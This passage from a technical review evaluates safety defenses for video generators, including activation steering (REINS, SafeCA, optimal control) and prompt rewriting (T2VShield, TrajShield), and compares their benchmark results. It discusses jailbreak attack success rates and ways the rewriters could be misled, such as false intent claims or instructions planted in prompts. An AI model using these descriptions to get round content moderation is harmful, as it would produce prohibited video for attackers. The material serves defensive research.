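Shin and colleagues found that steering doesn't combine well with another defense, retraining a generator so that it no longer produces a concept. A retrained image model may hardly respond to the word "nudity," so the unsafe term in the guidance formula becomes very small. If that term falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in the earlier example, the correction shrinks from 4.0 to 0.25 and the result is 7.25 instead of 3.5. Other prompts can still produce nudity, because the model has only lost the connection to the explicit words.

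Of the images that one retrained model generated from 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, 92.6% contained no detectable nudity. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share to 93.7%, while adding SAFREE lowered it to 84.2%.

The results for violence were more mixed. In the most lightly retrained model, Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of safe images from 18.7% to 58.0%, but it reduced similarity to the original generator's images about as much as stronger retraining did. Stronger retraining without steering produced 61.3% safe images, so steering offered no better balance between safety and fidelity.

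Shin and colleagues restored the effect by replacing the words with a learned embedding. They generated harmful images with the original model and searched for an embedding that made the retrained model reproduce them, which took about 15 minutes per model. Using this embedding as the unsafe description in Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of images without nudity from 71.6% to 98.9% in another retrained model. It also changed the images more, lowering their similarity to the original generator's images from 0.74 to 0.63. An operator who wants to combine retraining and steering on video should therefore test the two together.

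### Imperfect judges and harm that the prompt doesn't mention

Nearly all of these harm figures depend on automated judges. The nudity tests use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, so the defense is counted as successful even if steering adds clothes but leaves the scene sexual. Using the same detector to steer and to judge would inflate the results further, because the system could exploit that detector's weaknesses. Choi and Yoon avoided this by steering with one detector and judging with another.

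GPT-4o can recognize a wider range of harm, but in the SafeSora tests it received the original prompt along with the frames. Although it was instructed to judge only the frames, a violent prompt might still make it rate a harmless video as more dangerous, which would make the defense look worse than it is. It would help to measure this bias if people rated both videos in a pair without seeing the prompt.

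The test prompts also limit what the results show. The SafeSora prompts mostly name the harm, while the automated attacks search for wording that produces the same content. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when a prompt is much more implicit.

Noise guidance could still act on an implicit request, such as the one for a man in red syrup, if the network's estimate for syrup resembled its estimate for bloodshed. But then it might also remove the syrup from a legitimate comedy sketch. Measuring both effects would require pairs of prompts that describe similar-looking videos but differ in purpose, which neither SafeSora nor the tests with unrelated objects provides.

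## Paired-generation experiments: steering hidden states and attention

Text guidance needs a written description of what to avoid. Three defenses from 2026 instead use the generator's own activations to learn what unsafe or abnormal generation looks like, then change those activations at run time. REINS, by Kundu and colleagues, shifts the hidden state. SafeCA weakens the influence of particular words. The third method, based on optimal control, calculates a new correction at every layer.

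### Finding a safety direction

Kundu and colleagues start with 500 prompts likely to produce harmful videos. The undefended generator makes a video from each prompt, and a classifier labels the video safe or unsafe. During each run, the system records the hidden state, which has one vector per patch, at the candidate layers. It averages these vectors over all patches and the first half of the denoising steps. This gives each video $i$ one vector $r_i$ per layer, with roughly 1,900 to 4,100 numbers depending on the generator.

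The next step is to find the direction along which these vectors depend most on the safety label. Kundu and colleagues use supervised principal component analysis, which looks for the unit vector $u$ that maximizes

$$u^\top R^\top H\,YY^\top H R\,u$$

Here $R$ stacks the video vectors, $Y$ holds the labels and $H$ subtracts the averages. With only two labels, the solution is the difference between the average safe vector and the average unsafe one, scaled to length 1:

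$$\delta=\frac{\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

If the safe videos average (0.2, 0.9) and the unsafe ones (0.8, 0.1), then $\delta$ is (−0.6, 0.8). Because each video's vector is an average over its patches, it mostly reflects whatever fills most of the video. Half a second of gore in a five-second clip affects only about a tenth of the patches, so such brief harm probably contributes little to the direction.

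### Adding it at a middle layer

When a user requests a video, REINS adds the direction to the vector $h_j$ of every patch $j$ at one layer, during the first half of the denoising steps. It then restores the original size of each channel, meaning each position in the vector:

$$\tilde h_j=h_j+\lambda\,\delta,\qquad \hat h_j=\tilde h_j\odot\frac{\lVert h\rVert_{\text{tok}}}{\lVert\tilde h\rVert_{\text{tok}}}$$

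Here $\lambda$ is the strength, $\odot$ is channel-by-channel multiplication, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\text{tok}}$ is the size of a channel measured over all patches. Suppose the second channel has the values 3 and −4 in a video with two patches, so its size is 5. With $\lambda=5$ and the direction above, REINS adds 4 to both values, which gives 7 and 0 and a size of 7. Multiplying by 5/7 then gives 5 and 0. The pattern has moved toward the safe side, but the channel's size is still 5. Without this rescaling, Kundu and colleagues saw oversaturated colors and color drift.

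The right strength varies between generators, from 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B. Kundu and colleagues found that it grows roughly as $\rho^{1.3}$, where $\rho$ is the size of the hidden state divided by its cosine similarity to $\delta$. Doubling $\rho$ multiplies the estimated strength by about 2.5. An operator can use this estimate as a starting point for a new generator without a full search.

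The choice of layer matters as much as the steering strength. Steering worked best about halfway through the network, for example at block 15 of 30 in Wan2.1-1.3B, even though the dependence between hidden states and safety labels grows steadily with depth. Early layers haven't yet combined the prompt and the emerging video into recognizable content. In late layers, few blocks remain to turn the shift into a coherent scene, and strong steering there made the video collapse. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar division in image generators, where middle layers mix text and picture information and late ones are tied to rendering.

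The collapsed videos all counted as safe, because a classifier finds nothing harmful in a ruined picture. Kundu and colleagues therefore considered only the layers where quality stayed close to the undefended model's, and chose the one with the highest share of safe videos. The same problem affects any steering result that reports safety without quality.

### Results on nine generators

Kundu and colleagues evaluated REINS on 500 new prompts per dataset, generating each video with and without steering from the same random seed. A reward model called VideoAlign then compared the two videos in each pair. The table gives the percentage of safe videos without and with REINS, then the percentage of comparisons the steered video won on visual quality, where 50% means equal quality.

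| Generator | SafeSora, safe (%) | Visual wins (%) | SafeWatch-Bench, safe (%) | Visual wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56 / 92 | 62.0 | 29 / 54 | 76.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 45 / 60 | 54.0 | 30 / 39 | 56.0 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 52 / 72 | 51.5 | 24 / 44 | 46.5 |
| Mochi-1 | 41 / 62 | 49.0 | 44 / 50 | 55.5 |
| Allegro | 51 / 65 | 25.5 | 32 / 43 | 45.5 |
| LTX-Video | 75 / 99 | 62.5 | 46 / 74 | 36.0 |
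| CogVideoX-5B, from images | 47 / 70 | 20.0 | 8 / 30 | 59.0 |
| LTX-Video, from images | 50 / 77 | 12.0 | 6 / 58 | 38.0 |
| Wan2.2-5B, from images | 44 / 65 | 13.0 | 3 / 18 | 14.0 |
| Mean | 51 / 74 | 38.9 | 25 / 46 | 47.4 |

Steering reduced unsafe output from every generator on both datasets, but 26% of videos on SafeSora and 54% on SafeWatch-Bench were still unsafe. REINS would therefore need an output check behind it. The gains also varied widely. After steering, LTX-Video produced almost no unsafe videos from SafeSora's text prompts, while 82% of the videos Wan2.2 generated from images on SafeWatch-Bench were still unsafe.

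Visual quality fell mainly in image-to-video generation. On SafeSora, the average win rate was 50.8% for the six text-to-video models but only 15.0% for the three image-to-video models. This may be because the conditioning image ties the video to a particular scene, so a shift away from that scene creates a conflict. Motion quality held up better, with average win rates of 49.2% on SafeSora and 61.9% on SafeWatch-Bench.

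Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results on harmless prompts. This is a serious gap, because REINS adds the same shift to every video, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The quality scores above don't measure the effect on harmless requests, because they compare two videos made from a harmful prompt, where the defense is meant to change the content.

The safety scores may also be inflated, because the same classifier labeled the calibration videos and judged the steered ones. Kundu and colleagues checked for this with a second classifier, trained on the other dataset, and found the same pattern. Human ratings would still be stronger evidence, because the two classifiers have the same design and image encoder and may make the same mistakes.

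### Jailbreak prompts and the noisy latent

Kundu and colleagues also ran Wan2.1-1.3B on the first 500 prompts from MMA-Diffusion without recalculating the direction. The share of safe videos rose from 42% to 79%, compared with a rise from 52% to 72% on SafeSora prompts. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded. But the prompts predate REINS and target sexual content, so the test shows little about adaptive attackers or other kinds of harm.

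The paper compares REINS with a prompt filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which raised the safe share by 15 points on SafeSora prompts and by 19 points on the attack prompts, from 42% to 61%. The filter was less effective than REINS in both cases, but its gain didn't shrink under attack, so these results don't support the paper's description of its protection as collapsing.

In a second comparison, Kundu and colleagues calculated a direction in the same way from the noisy latent instead of the hidden state. Adding it at low strength had no visible effect, and adding it at high strength reduced the video to noise or a single color. No setting made videos safer while keeping them intact. Safety therefore seems to correspond to a simple direction in the hidden state but not in the latent, where noise and low-level picture statistics dominate during the early steps.

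Other evidence supports this. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* found that hidden states from block 10 of 30 separated harmful from harmless chunks far better than the clean latent did, although its scorer was a small transformer rather than a linear model. Khatri and Prabhu's probe could detect pornography in the clean latent, so the latent still contains usable information, but that probe was nonlinear.

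### SafeCA: damping unusual attention to words

Liang and colleagues looked for signs of a jailbreak in cross-attention, where the words of the prompt influence the video. They ran 128 jailbreak prompts and 128 clean ones and recorded attention features at 20 denoising steps in 28 blocks. The features of the two groups diverged as generation continued, most clearly in the deeper blocks. SafeCA uses this difference. It learns the attention patterns of clean prompts and weakens the influence of words whose attention departs from them.

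About 64 clean prompts were enough to learn the normal range. For the first 60 denoising steps and the 16 blocks with the largest differences, the system stores the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attention features. It also stores their main directions of variation and a threshold $\tau$, set, for example, at the 85th percentile of the clean deviations. These values come from clean prompts alone, but selecting the 16 blocks also requires jailbreak prompts.

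During generation, SafeCA multiplies each word's key and value by a gate $G$ between 0.001 and 1. If $a$ is the attention response to the word, the gate is the product of three factors:

$$G_1=\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\max\big(0,\tfrac{a-\mu}{\sigma}-\tau\big)\Big)$$

$$G_2=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(a,\;\mu-k\sigma,\;\mu+k\sigma)}{a},\qquad G_3=1-\eta\,s(d-\tau)$$

The first factor, attention masking, reduces responses that are far above normal. The second, energy normalization, moves every response toward a narrow band around the mean. The third, the semantic adapter, depends on the distance $d$ between the whole attention pattern and the clean patterns, where $s$ is a smooth function such as the sigmoid. The settings are $\gamma=0.7$, $k=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$.

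Suppose a word normally gets a response of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a suspicious prompt produces 0.16, three standard deviations above the mean. With $\tau=1$, the first factor is $e^{-1.4}\approx0.25$. The band ends at 0.104, so the second factor is 0.104/0.16 = 0.65. The third is at least 0.95 if $s$ is a sigmoid. The product is about 0.15, so the word's key and value shrink to about 15% of their original size. The smaller value reduces the word's contribution to the video. Shrinking the key alone wouldn't remove the word, because a query-key score of zero still gives it a positive weight.

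Liang and colleagues switched on the three parts one after another. They measured attack success on 280 jailbreak prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* and changes to legitimate video on 100 clean prompts. SSIM measures how closely the frames match those from the undefended model, where 1 means identical frames. Semantic distance measures how much the content changes, where 0 means no change.

| Active parts | Attack success (%) | SSIM, clean prompts | Semantic distance, clean prompts |
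|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention masking | 34.72 | 0.3312 | 0.0179 |
| + energy normalization | 27.81 | 0.3375 | 0.0224 |
| + semantic adapter | 23.93 | 0.3449 | 0.0316 |

Attention masking accounts for almost two thirds of the total improvement. The semantic adapter prevented about 11 more unsafe videos out of 280. Liang and colleagues credit the adapter with restoring quality on clean prompts, but in the table only SSIM recovers, and only slightly. Semantic distance, where lower is better, rose by about 40%.

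An SSIM of about 0.34 means that harmless prompts gave visibly different videos. They weren't necessarily worse, because a small change early in the run can alter the whole composition, and measured flicker stayed close to the undefended level. The settings make some change almost unavoidable. If clean responses follow a bell curve, about 42% of them lie above the 0.2-standard-deviation band, so energy normalization weakens many ordinary words.

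SafeCA also reduced the success rates of existing attacks. For example, the rate for T2V-OptJail, which optimizes prompts for video generators, fell from 59.29% to 24.33%. SafeCA is weakest against requests whose words get normal attention. The prompt about a man in red syrup contains nothing unusual, so SafeCA may well leave it alone, while REINS would shift it like any other video. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss prompts whose harmful meaning emerges only over a long stretch of video.

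SafeCA can also trace unusual attention back to individual words and remove them from the prompt, which makes it usable with commercial generators. In the example for OpenAI's Sora, it deleted a bikini from a beach scene. Many services would consider a bikini on a beach an ordinary request, so a defense like this can also change legitimate video.

### Corrections calculated by optimal control

REINS adds a fixed shift, even if the video is already moving toward safety, and doesn't calculate how later layers will amplify or weaken it. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, treat generation as a process to be controlled. At every layer and step, their system measures how far the activations are from a target and chooses a correction that balances moving closer to the target against keeping the change small.

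For each category of harm, they wrote 20 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe. The differences between the activations within each pair show how the category appears inside the network. But a complete activation of Wan2.1-14B for a 41-frame clip contains 87.9 million numbers. Describing how each of them affects each number in the next layer would take more than 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues therefore keep only the 64 directions in which the pairs differ most, and approximate the network's behavior there by a linear rule:

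$$e_{s+1}\approx A_s e_s+B_s u_s$$

The index $s$ runs over every layer of every denoising step, $e_s$ is the deviation from the target in the 64 directions, and $u_s$ is the correction. The matrix $A_s$ describes how the network changes the deviation without the correction, and $B_s$ describes the effect of the correction. These matrices were similar across 20 prompts, so the system can calculate them once and reuse them.

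The controller minimizes the sum of the squared deviations, weighted by $q$, and the squared corrections, weighted by $r$. For a single number and a single layer, the best correction is

$$u=-\frac{q\,a\,b}{q\,b^2+r}\,e$$

Suppose the deviation is 1, each unit of correction changes the next deviation by $b=0.5$, and the weights are $q=10$ and $r=2.5$. If the network would carry the deviation forward unchanged ($a=1$), the correction is −1. If the network would halve it ($a=0.5$), the correction is −0.5. For the whole network, the controller works backward from the last layer, so each correction accounts for the later layers.

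The result is a matrix $K_s$ for every layer and step. During generation, the correction is

$$u_s=\big(\beta_s^*-v_s^\top z_s\big)\,K_s v_s$$

where $z_s$ is the current activation in the 64 directions, $v_s$ is the direction from unsafe to safe, and $\beta_s^*$ is the target level along it. A video at the target gets no correction. In the main tests, the system reads the video's activations but adds the correction to the text embeddings that enter cross-attention. In a demonstration with the color red, changing the video's own activations also worked but caused more artifacts.

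Hong and colleagues tested the method on two generators that use only four denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance. Wan2.1-14B has 40 blocks, so a controller that acts at every block in each step can still correct the video up to 160 times. GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the prohibited content.

| Generator and category | Undefended, violations (%) | Steered, violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
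| Wan2.1-14B: copyright and trademarks | 71.0 | 37.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B: pornography | 50.0 | 9.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B: gore | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B: public figures | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B: sequential-action risk | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| **Wan2.1-14B: average** | 36.9 | 14.6 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5: violence | 32.0 | 22.2 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5: terrorism | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5: racism | 12.5 | 0.0 |
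| HunyuanVideo-1.5: sexual content | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5: animal abuse | 37.0 | 14.8 |
| **HunyuanVideo-1.5: average** | 31.5 | 12.2 |

The method worked best on sexual content. Judging by the reported margins of error, the improvements on terrorism and sequential-action risk amount to about two videos each, so they could be due to chance. The prompt pairs may explain part of the difference. The sexual pairs differ only in the word "naked." In one violence pair, the safe prompt describes friends laughing at a comedy in warm light, while the unsafe one describes a cinema shooting with flickering light and a chaotic camera. A direction learned from such pairs also captures lighting and camera style, which makes it less precise.

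Steering changed the videos considerably. GPT-4o described each steered video and its undefended counterpart, and the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.61 on Wan, compared with 0.67 for SAFREE. For gore, the similarity was only 0.41. Hong and colleagues argue that removing harm requires such changes, which is reasonable for harmful prompts, but the two benchmarks don't measure the effect on legitimate ones. Another drawback is that steering reduced movement. On HunyuanVideo, the share of animal-abuse videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%, which may account for some of the reduction in harm.

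### Labels, access and computation

All three methods need access to the generator's internal values. Only SafeCA's deletion of words also works through another firm's interface.

| | REINS | SafeCA | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration material | 500 videos with safe or unsafe labels | About 64 clean prompts, plus jailbreak prompts to choose blocks | 20 prompt pairs per category |
| What it changes | Hidden state at one middle layer | Keys and values of words in 16 blocks | Text embeddings at every layer |
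| Adapts to the request | No | Yes, word by word | Yes, by distance from the target |
| Main computing cost | Generating the calibration videos | 0.1 seconds per video | Calculating and storing the linear model |

REINS needs the most labels. Its classifier can label the 500 videos automatically, but training that classifier required a large annotated dataset. The whole REINS procedure, including evaluation, took less than 24 GPU-hours for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the shift adds almost no time. Optimal control needs few examples but much more storage. A projection from 87.9 million numbers to 64 takes about 11 GB at 16 bits per number, and Wan's layers need at least three such projections. Hong and colleagues warn that the linear approximation may be less accurate for adversarial prompts.

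### Does one direction capture safety?

Kundu and colleagues conclude that a single direction is enough to separate safe from unsafe generation. This result follows partly from the method, because the calculation can return only one direction when there are two labels. They also report that one direction captures about 68% of the safety-related variation. That figure must come from more detailed labels, presumably the classifier's scores for 7 or 13 categories. According to the appendix, the system takes up to six components and merges them into one weighted direction.

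The better evidence in REINS is practical, since steering with more directions raised the share of safe videos only slightly and reduced quality more. But REINS reports no results by harm category, so an average improvement could hide categories that barely changed. There is reason to expect this, because Xiang and colleagues found that text-guidance directions for different harms can oppose each other.

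Removing a single direction can also remove harmless content. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate direction for each concept from five prompt pairs. They note that the direction for pornography can overlap with those for "woman" and "man." For example, if "woman" is (1, 0) and the unsafe direction is (0.8, 0.6), removing the unsafe part leaves (0.36, −0.48), which cuts the "woman" component by 64%. They therefore restrict the correction to a small subspace that varies with the unsafe concept but not with neutral ones such as dogs and trees. In Hong and colleagues' test on Wan, however, the method lowered violations only from 36.9% to 36.3%, because stronger settings caused severe artifacts.

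The best direction may also change during generation. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, argue that a fixed vector can't adapt as an image develops from noise to fine detail, and often changes the whole picture. They recalculate the direction at every step from the differences between the model's predictions for the user's prompt, an unwanted concept and a safe replacement. On the image generator FLUX, this reduced detected nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts from 70.7% to 37.3%. The method requires additional runs of the network at each step.

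Language models allow a more direct comparison across categories. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate direction for each of seven kinds of harm and weights them by the estimated risk in each prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of successful defense was 72.4% without steering, 87.1% with conventional steering that adds a fixed direction, and 92.7% with the weighted directions. The fixed direction achieved most of the gain, and adapting to the category added a smaller but useful amount. Video may behave differently, but Hong and colleagues' results also vary widely by category, even though they supplied the right direction for each one. A real service would first have to work out which category a request belongs to.

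Differences between policies are harder to accommodate than differences between categories. A horror-film service may allow gore and prohibit nudity, while a medical one may need both. With REINS, such a service would have to relabel the calibration videos and calculate a new direction. With optimal control, it could leave out the controller for gore. SafeCA has no categories, so the service could change its policy only by choosing different clean prompts. Exceptions that depend on context, such as allowing breastfeeding but not pornography, would be difficult for any direction that mainly represents bare skin.

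## Pipeline trials of prompt rewriting

A company that buys video through another firm's interface can't steer the generator, but it can replace a risky prompt with a safer one before sending it. The first component of *Agentic Moderation* (2025), a system for vision-language models, blocks a request, reframes it with safe alternatives, or forwards it.

Reframing suits requests that are risky but may well be legitimate. A director who asks for a violent quarrel gets a tense one instead of an error message. Safety rewriting also fits into existing pipelines, since generators such as Wan already rewrite prompts to improve video quality. For the video generator *Waver* (2025), GPT-4.1 adds actions when the user has described too little to fill the clip. But a model that has to fill ten seconds of an argument may add a punch the user didn't ask for, so the safety rewrite should come after the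 quality rewrite or be part of it.

For video, the rewriter also has to predict what the generator will show when it animates the described scenes and joins them. The prompt "Two neighbors argue at the top of a staircase. Then one of them is lying at the bottom" contains no violent words, but the generator has to show how the neighbor got there, and a push is an obvious choice.

### How T2VShield rewrites a prompt

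T2VShield, by Siyuan Liang and co-authors, appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in April 2026. It rewrites the prompt, sends the new text to the generator and checks the finished video. It doesn't use the generator's internal values.

The rewriter is a vision-language model, mainly LLaVA-7B, that works through a template with nine steps. For the staircase prompt, its answers might be:

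1. Surface meaning: two people argue, and one ends up at the foot of the stairs.
2. Author's intent: to show a quarrel that gets out of hand.
3. Desired effect: shock.
4. Risk class: violence.
5. Unsafe elements: "lying at the bottom."
6. Strategy: replace the fall with a departure.
7. Examples: compare the prompt with similar safe and unsafe descriptions.
8. Self-check: no violence remains.
9. Final sentence: "Two neighbors argue at the top of a staircase until one of them walks down and leaves."

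If the self-check still finds a risk, the system refuses the request.

The examples for step 7 come from a pool of 717 harmful and 143 safe videos with descriptions, taken from the SafeWatch dataset. The system ranks each harmful example $j$ by

$$\text{score}_j=\cos(z_x,z_j)+0.2\,c_j$$

where $z_x$ and $z_j$ are the text embeddings of the prompt and the example. The term $c_j$ measures how closely the example is connected to other harmful ones. Suppose a fall from a ladder has a text similarity of 0.60 and no connections, while a shove in a street fight has a similarity of 0.58 and $c_j=0.15$. The scores are 0.60 and 0.61, so the system prefers the street fight. It then adds the safe example most similar to the one it chose, which shows the rewriter how an acceptable version of a similar scene might look.

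### The output detector

T2VShield's detector examines the video as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames, and in segments of about 5 frames, with some overlap. In each segment, an image classifier checks sampled frames for unsafe content. A vision-language model also describes the frames, and text classifiers check the description for violations and ambiguous wording. If any check flags any segment, the system blocks the whole video.

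The short segments help detect brief harmful content. Half a second of gore (8 frames) fills at least four of the five frames in one of the shortest segments. Unlike pooled frame scores, a written description can also capture the order of events, such as a push followed by a fall.

However, blocking a video on a single flag lets false alarms add up, as in the Cosmos filter. An 81-frame clip has at least 22 segments. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the detector would block about 20% of harmless videos. The share would be lower if overlapping segments share errors. The preprint gives no false positive rate.

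### Trials on five generators

The T2VShield trials used 280 jailbreak prompts, 20 from each of 14 categories in *T2VSafetyBench*, and 50 harmful descriptions from SafeWatch. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, and people also rated the videos. The table gives attack success rates without the defense, then with it. The preprint doesn't name the prompt set for the three commercial generators, but it was presumably the jailbreak set.

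| Generator and prompts | GPT-4o's verdicts (%) | Human ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, jailbreak | 52.9 / 17.2 | 56.0 / 19.6 |
| CogVideoX, jailbreak | 55.6 / 22.4 | 47.7 / not reported |
| Open-Sora, SafeWatch | 49.2 / 16.8 | 54.3 / 18.2 |
| CogVideoX, SafeWatch | 47.8 / 12.3 | 52.0 / 13.0 |
| Kling | 75.5 / 9.1 | 74.4 / 11.3 |
| Pika | 31.3 / 14.7 | 32.3 / 14.2 |
| Luma | 28.7 / 14.2 | 28.1 / 14.9 |

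The human ratings support GPT-4o's verdicts, so the automated judge alone doesn't explain the improvement. The SafeWatch results are less convincing than the jailbreak results because the rewriter's examples came from the same dataset, and the preprint doesn't mention excluding the test descriptions from the example pool. In the SafeCA comparison, Liang and colleagues measured a 29.7% success rate with T2VShield, higher than any defended rate in the table.

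The researchers also ran 300 everyday prompts from MSVD, a collection of video captions, through Open-Sora. The CLIP similarity between prompt and video was 0.158 without T2VShield and 0.163 with it, and two measures of video quality hardly changed. However, the test could barely have detected a loss. When the researchers retrained CogVideoX so heavily that it produced no harmful videos, its similarity on harmless prompts fell from 0.299 to 0.145, and its quality collapsed. Open-Sora's score was already almost that low without T2VShield. The results also don't include how many of the 300 requests T2VShield refused or blocked.

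### What rewriting and detection each contributed

In a further test on Open-Sora, the researchers switched on the parts separately.

| Active parts | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 51.1 |
| LLaVA + output detector | 42.2 |
| LLaVA + step-by-step reasoning | 44.7 |
| LLaVA + reasoning + examples | 29.7 |
| All parts | 22.4 |

The retrieved examples account for more than half of the total improvement. LLaVA without the reasoning steps or examples barely improved on the 52.9% attack success rate seen with no defense. The output detector stopped only about a quarter of the harmful videos that remained after full rewriting. On Kling, where the improvement was largest, three simpler output checks each lowered the success rate by less than two points, so rewriting probably accounts for most of the improvement there too.

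Small differences in these results don't mean much, because the same setup scored differently from one test to another. The full system scored 22.4% in this test and 17.2% in the main trial on the same generator. Reasoning with examples scored 29.7% here and 26.3% in a comparison of retrieval methods. In that comparison, picking examples by similarity alone gave 31.4%, so the more elaborate ranking may add little.

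One of the simpler output checks used GPT-4o as a filter on one frame per second. It lowered attack success on CogVideoX only from 55.6% to 47.2%, which also raises doubts about the judging, because GPT-4o was the judge too. Either the filter and the judge used different instructions or thresholds, or GPT-4o's answers varied between runs. Many of the videos may have been borderline.

The rewriter's ability matters more. When Qwen, a model with 2 billion parameters, rewrote the prompts, 33.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with less than 20% when GPT-4o or DeepSeek did.

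### TrajShield: predicting the action first

None of T2VShield's nine steps requires the model to predict how a scene will develop. If the staircase prompt ended after its first sentence, step 5 would find no unsafe words to list, but the generator might still make the argument turn violent. *TrajShield*, the later rewriting defense with the broadest tests, tries to address this weakness.

A language model first separates the fixed parts of the scene (people, place and style) from the action, and summarizes the user's creative goal. It then describes the action in three stages, filling in whatever the prompt leaves out. For the staircase, these might be an argument, a push and a neighbor lying at the bottom. Each stage $k$ gets three risk scores between 0 and 1, and the highest one counts:

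$$r_k=\max\big(r_k^{(c)},\,r_k^{(t)},\,r_k^{(p)}\big)$$

The content score $r_k^{(c)}$ rates the stage by itself, the transition score $r_k^{(t)}$ rates the change from the previous stage, and the prospective score $r_k^{(p)}$ rates where the action is heading. The first stage whose score exceeds a threshold becomes the trigger. If no stage's score exceeds it, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.

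Suppose the argument scores 0.1 for content and 0.4 for prospective risk, and the push scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the push is the trigger. The rewriter keeps the neighbors, the staircase and the argument, and replaces what follows with something similar but safe, perhaps one neighbor storming off. If the argument had scored 0.6 for prospective risk, it would have been the trigger, and the rewriter could have changed the whole action.

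The main test used 700 plainly worded unsafe prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* on six commercial generators. DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting and GPT-4o the judging. The average attack success rate fell from 70.2% to 17.8%. For three of the generators, *TrajShield* also reports results for simpler defenses:

| Defense | Pixverse 5.5 (%) | Veo 3.1 (%) | Sora 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.3 | 90.7 |
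| Keyword blacklist | 62.3 | 58.7 | 82.4 |
| Text classifier | 45.9 | 34.6 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary rewriting by a language model | 31.3 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| TrajShield | 15.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 |

TrajShield cut the success rate to at most half that of ordinary rewriting. Majority votes by three human annotators gave nearly the same figures. The comparison didn't include T2VShield, so it's unclear which of the two works better.

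With TrajShield in place, several existing attack methods succeeded about 6% to 21% of the time. That range includes SceneSplit and SPARK, which exploit the way a video unfolds and succeeded more than 93% of the time on undefended Sora 2. None of these attacks was adapted to TrajShield.

For prompts whose harm comes from how separate elements connect over time, the success rate fell from 72% to 13% on average. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, no unmodified prompt of this kind succeeded. Its generator was weaker and its clips also had to pass a filter, but the two judges may also have applied different standards for harm in such videos.

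In a test on Kling, the system without its final rewriting stage did worse than no defense. Violence prompts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% with no defense, and sequential-action prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 28%. The paper doesn't explain this. The incomplete system may have passed its predicted action on to the generator, turning a vague prompt into an explicit description of the harm. If so, predicting the action is useful only if the rewriting that follows works reliably.

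When TrajShield was run with five different language models, the average success rate of attacks on Kling varied only from 16% to 20%. For gore, however, the rate ranged from 16% to 42%, so an operator should test the rewriter on each prohibited category.

On 300 harmless MSVD prompts, similarity between prompt and video changed by at most 0.002 on Pixverse and Sora 2 and fell from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo. But everyday captions are an easy test, and prompts about arguments, stunts and contact sports would better show how often the model predicts violence the user never intended.

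### Misled rewriters and changed requests

A rewriter reads text written by an attacker, who could try to mislead it. T2VShield's model infers the author's intent from the prompt, so a false explanation could make a harmful request seem harmless. The prompt could also contain instructions aimed at the rewriter. Disguised wording can affect retrieval too, because the system picks examples by their similarity to the prompt. The self-check may then repeat the misreading, since the same model performs it. Neither team tested prompts written to fool its rewriter. T2VShield's output detector offers some protection because it checks the video instead of the prompt, but it missed most of the harmful videos that reached it.

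Rewriting can also spoil legitimate requests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an image generator, proposes that a good rewriter should leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged. TrajShield does this for every prompt below its risk threshold. T2VShield rewrites every prompt, and its template limits the result to one sentence, so a detailed request could lose much of its content. Tests with short captions like those in MSVD wouldn't reveal this loss.

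The changes can be large. In the preprint's examples, a frightening clown became a friendly one, a walking monster became a man in a robe on a beach, and the smoking World Trade Center became an ordinary building. Such changes would ruin a horror film or a history documentary, and, as with steering, the operator may not notice them.

A survey roughly measured T2VShield's effect by asking participants whether an audio clip matched a video made from a harmful prompt. They were right 89.7% of the time without T2VShield and 43.5% with it, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers count this as a success because the harmful scene no longer fits its soundtrack, but the result also shows that much of the requested scene can disappear.

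A prompt that looks safe can still produce an unsafe video. In *TEAR*, He, Hou and colleagues (2025) got prohibited video from harmless-looking prompts in over 80% of their tests. T2VShield keeps only rewritten prompts that pass its self-check, yet 29.7% of attacks still succeeded when it used reasoning and examples but no output detector. Those harmful videos therefore came from text that the rewriter had approved as safe.

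## Tests with input images and real people's likenesses

A prompt rewriter changes only the text, but many generators also accept a conditioning image from the user. The image can supply part or all of a harmful request. If it shows a real person, the operator also has to check whether that person agreed to appear in the video.

### How a picture conditions a video

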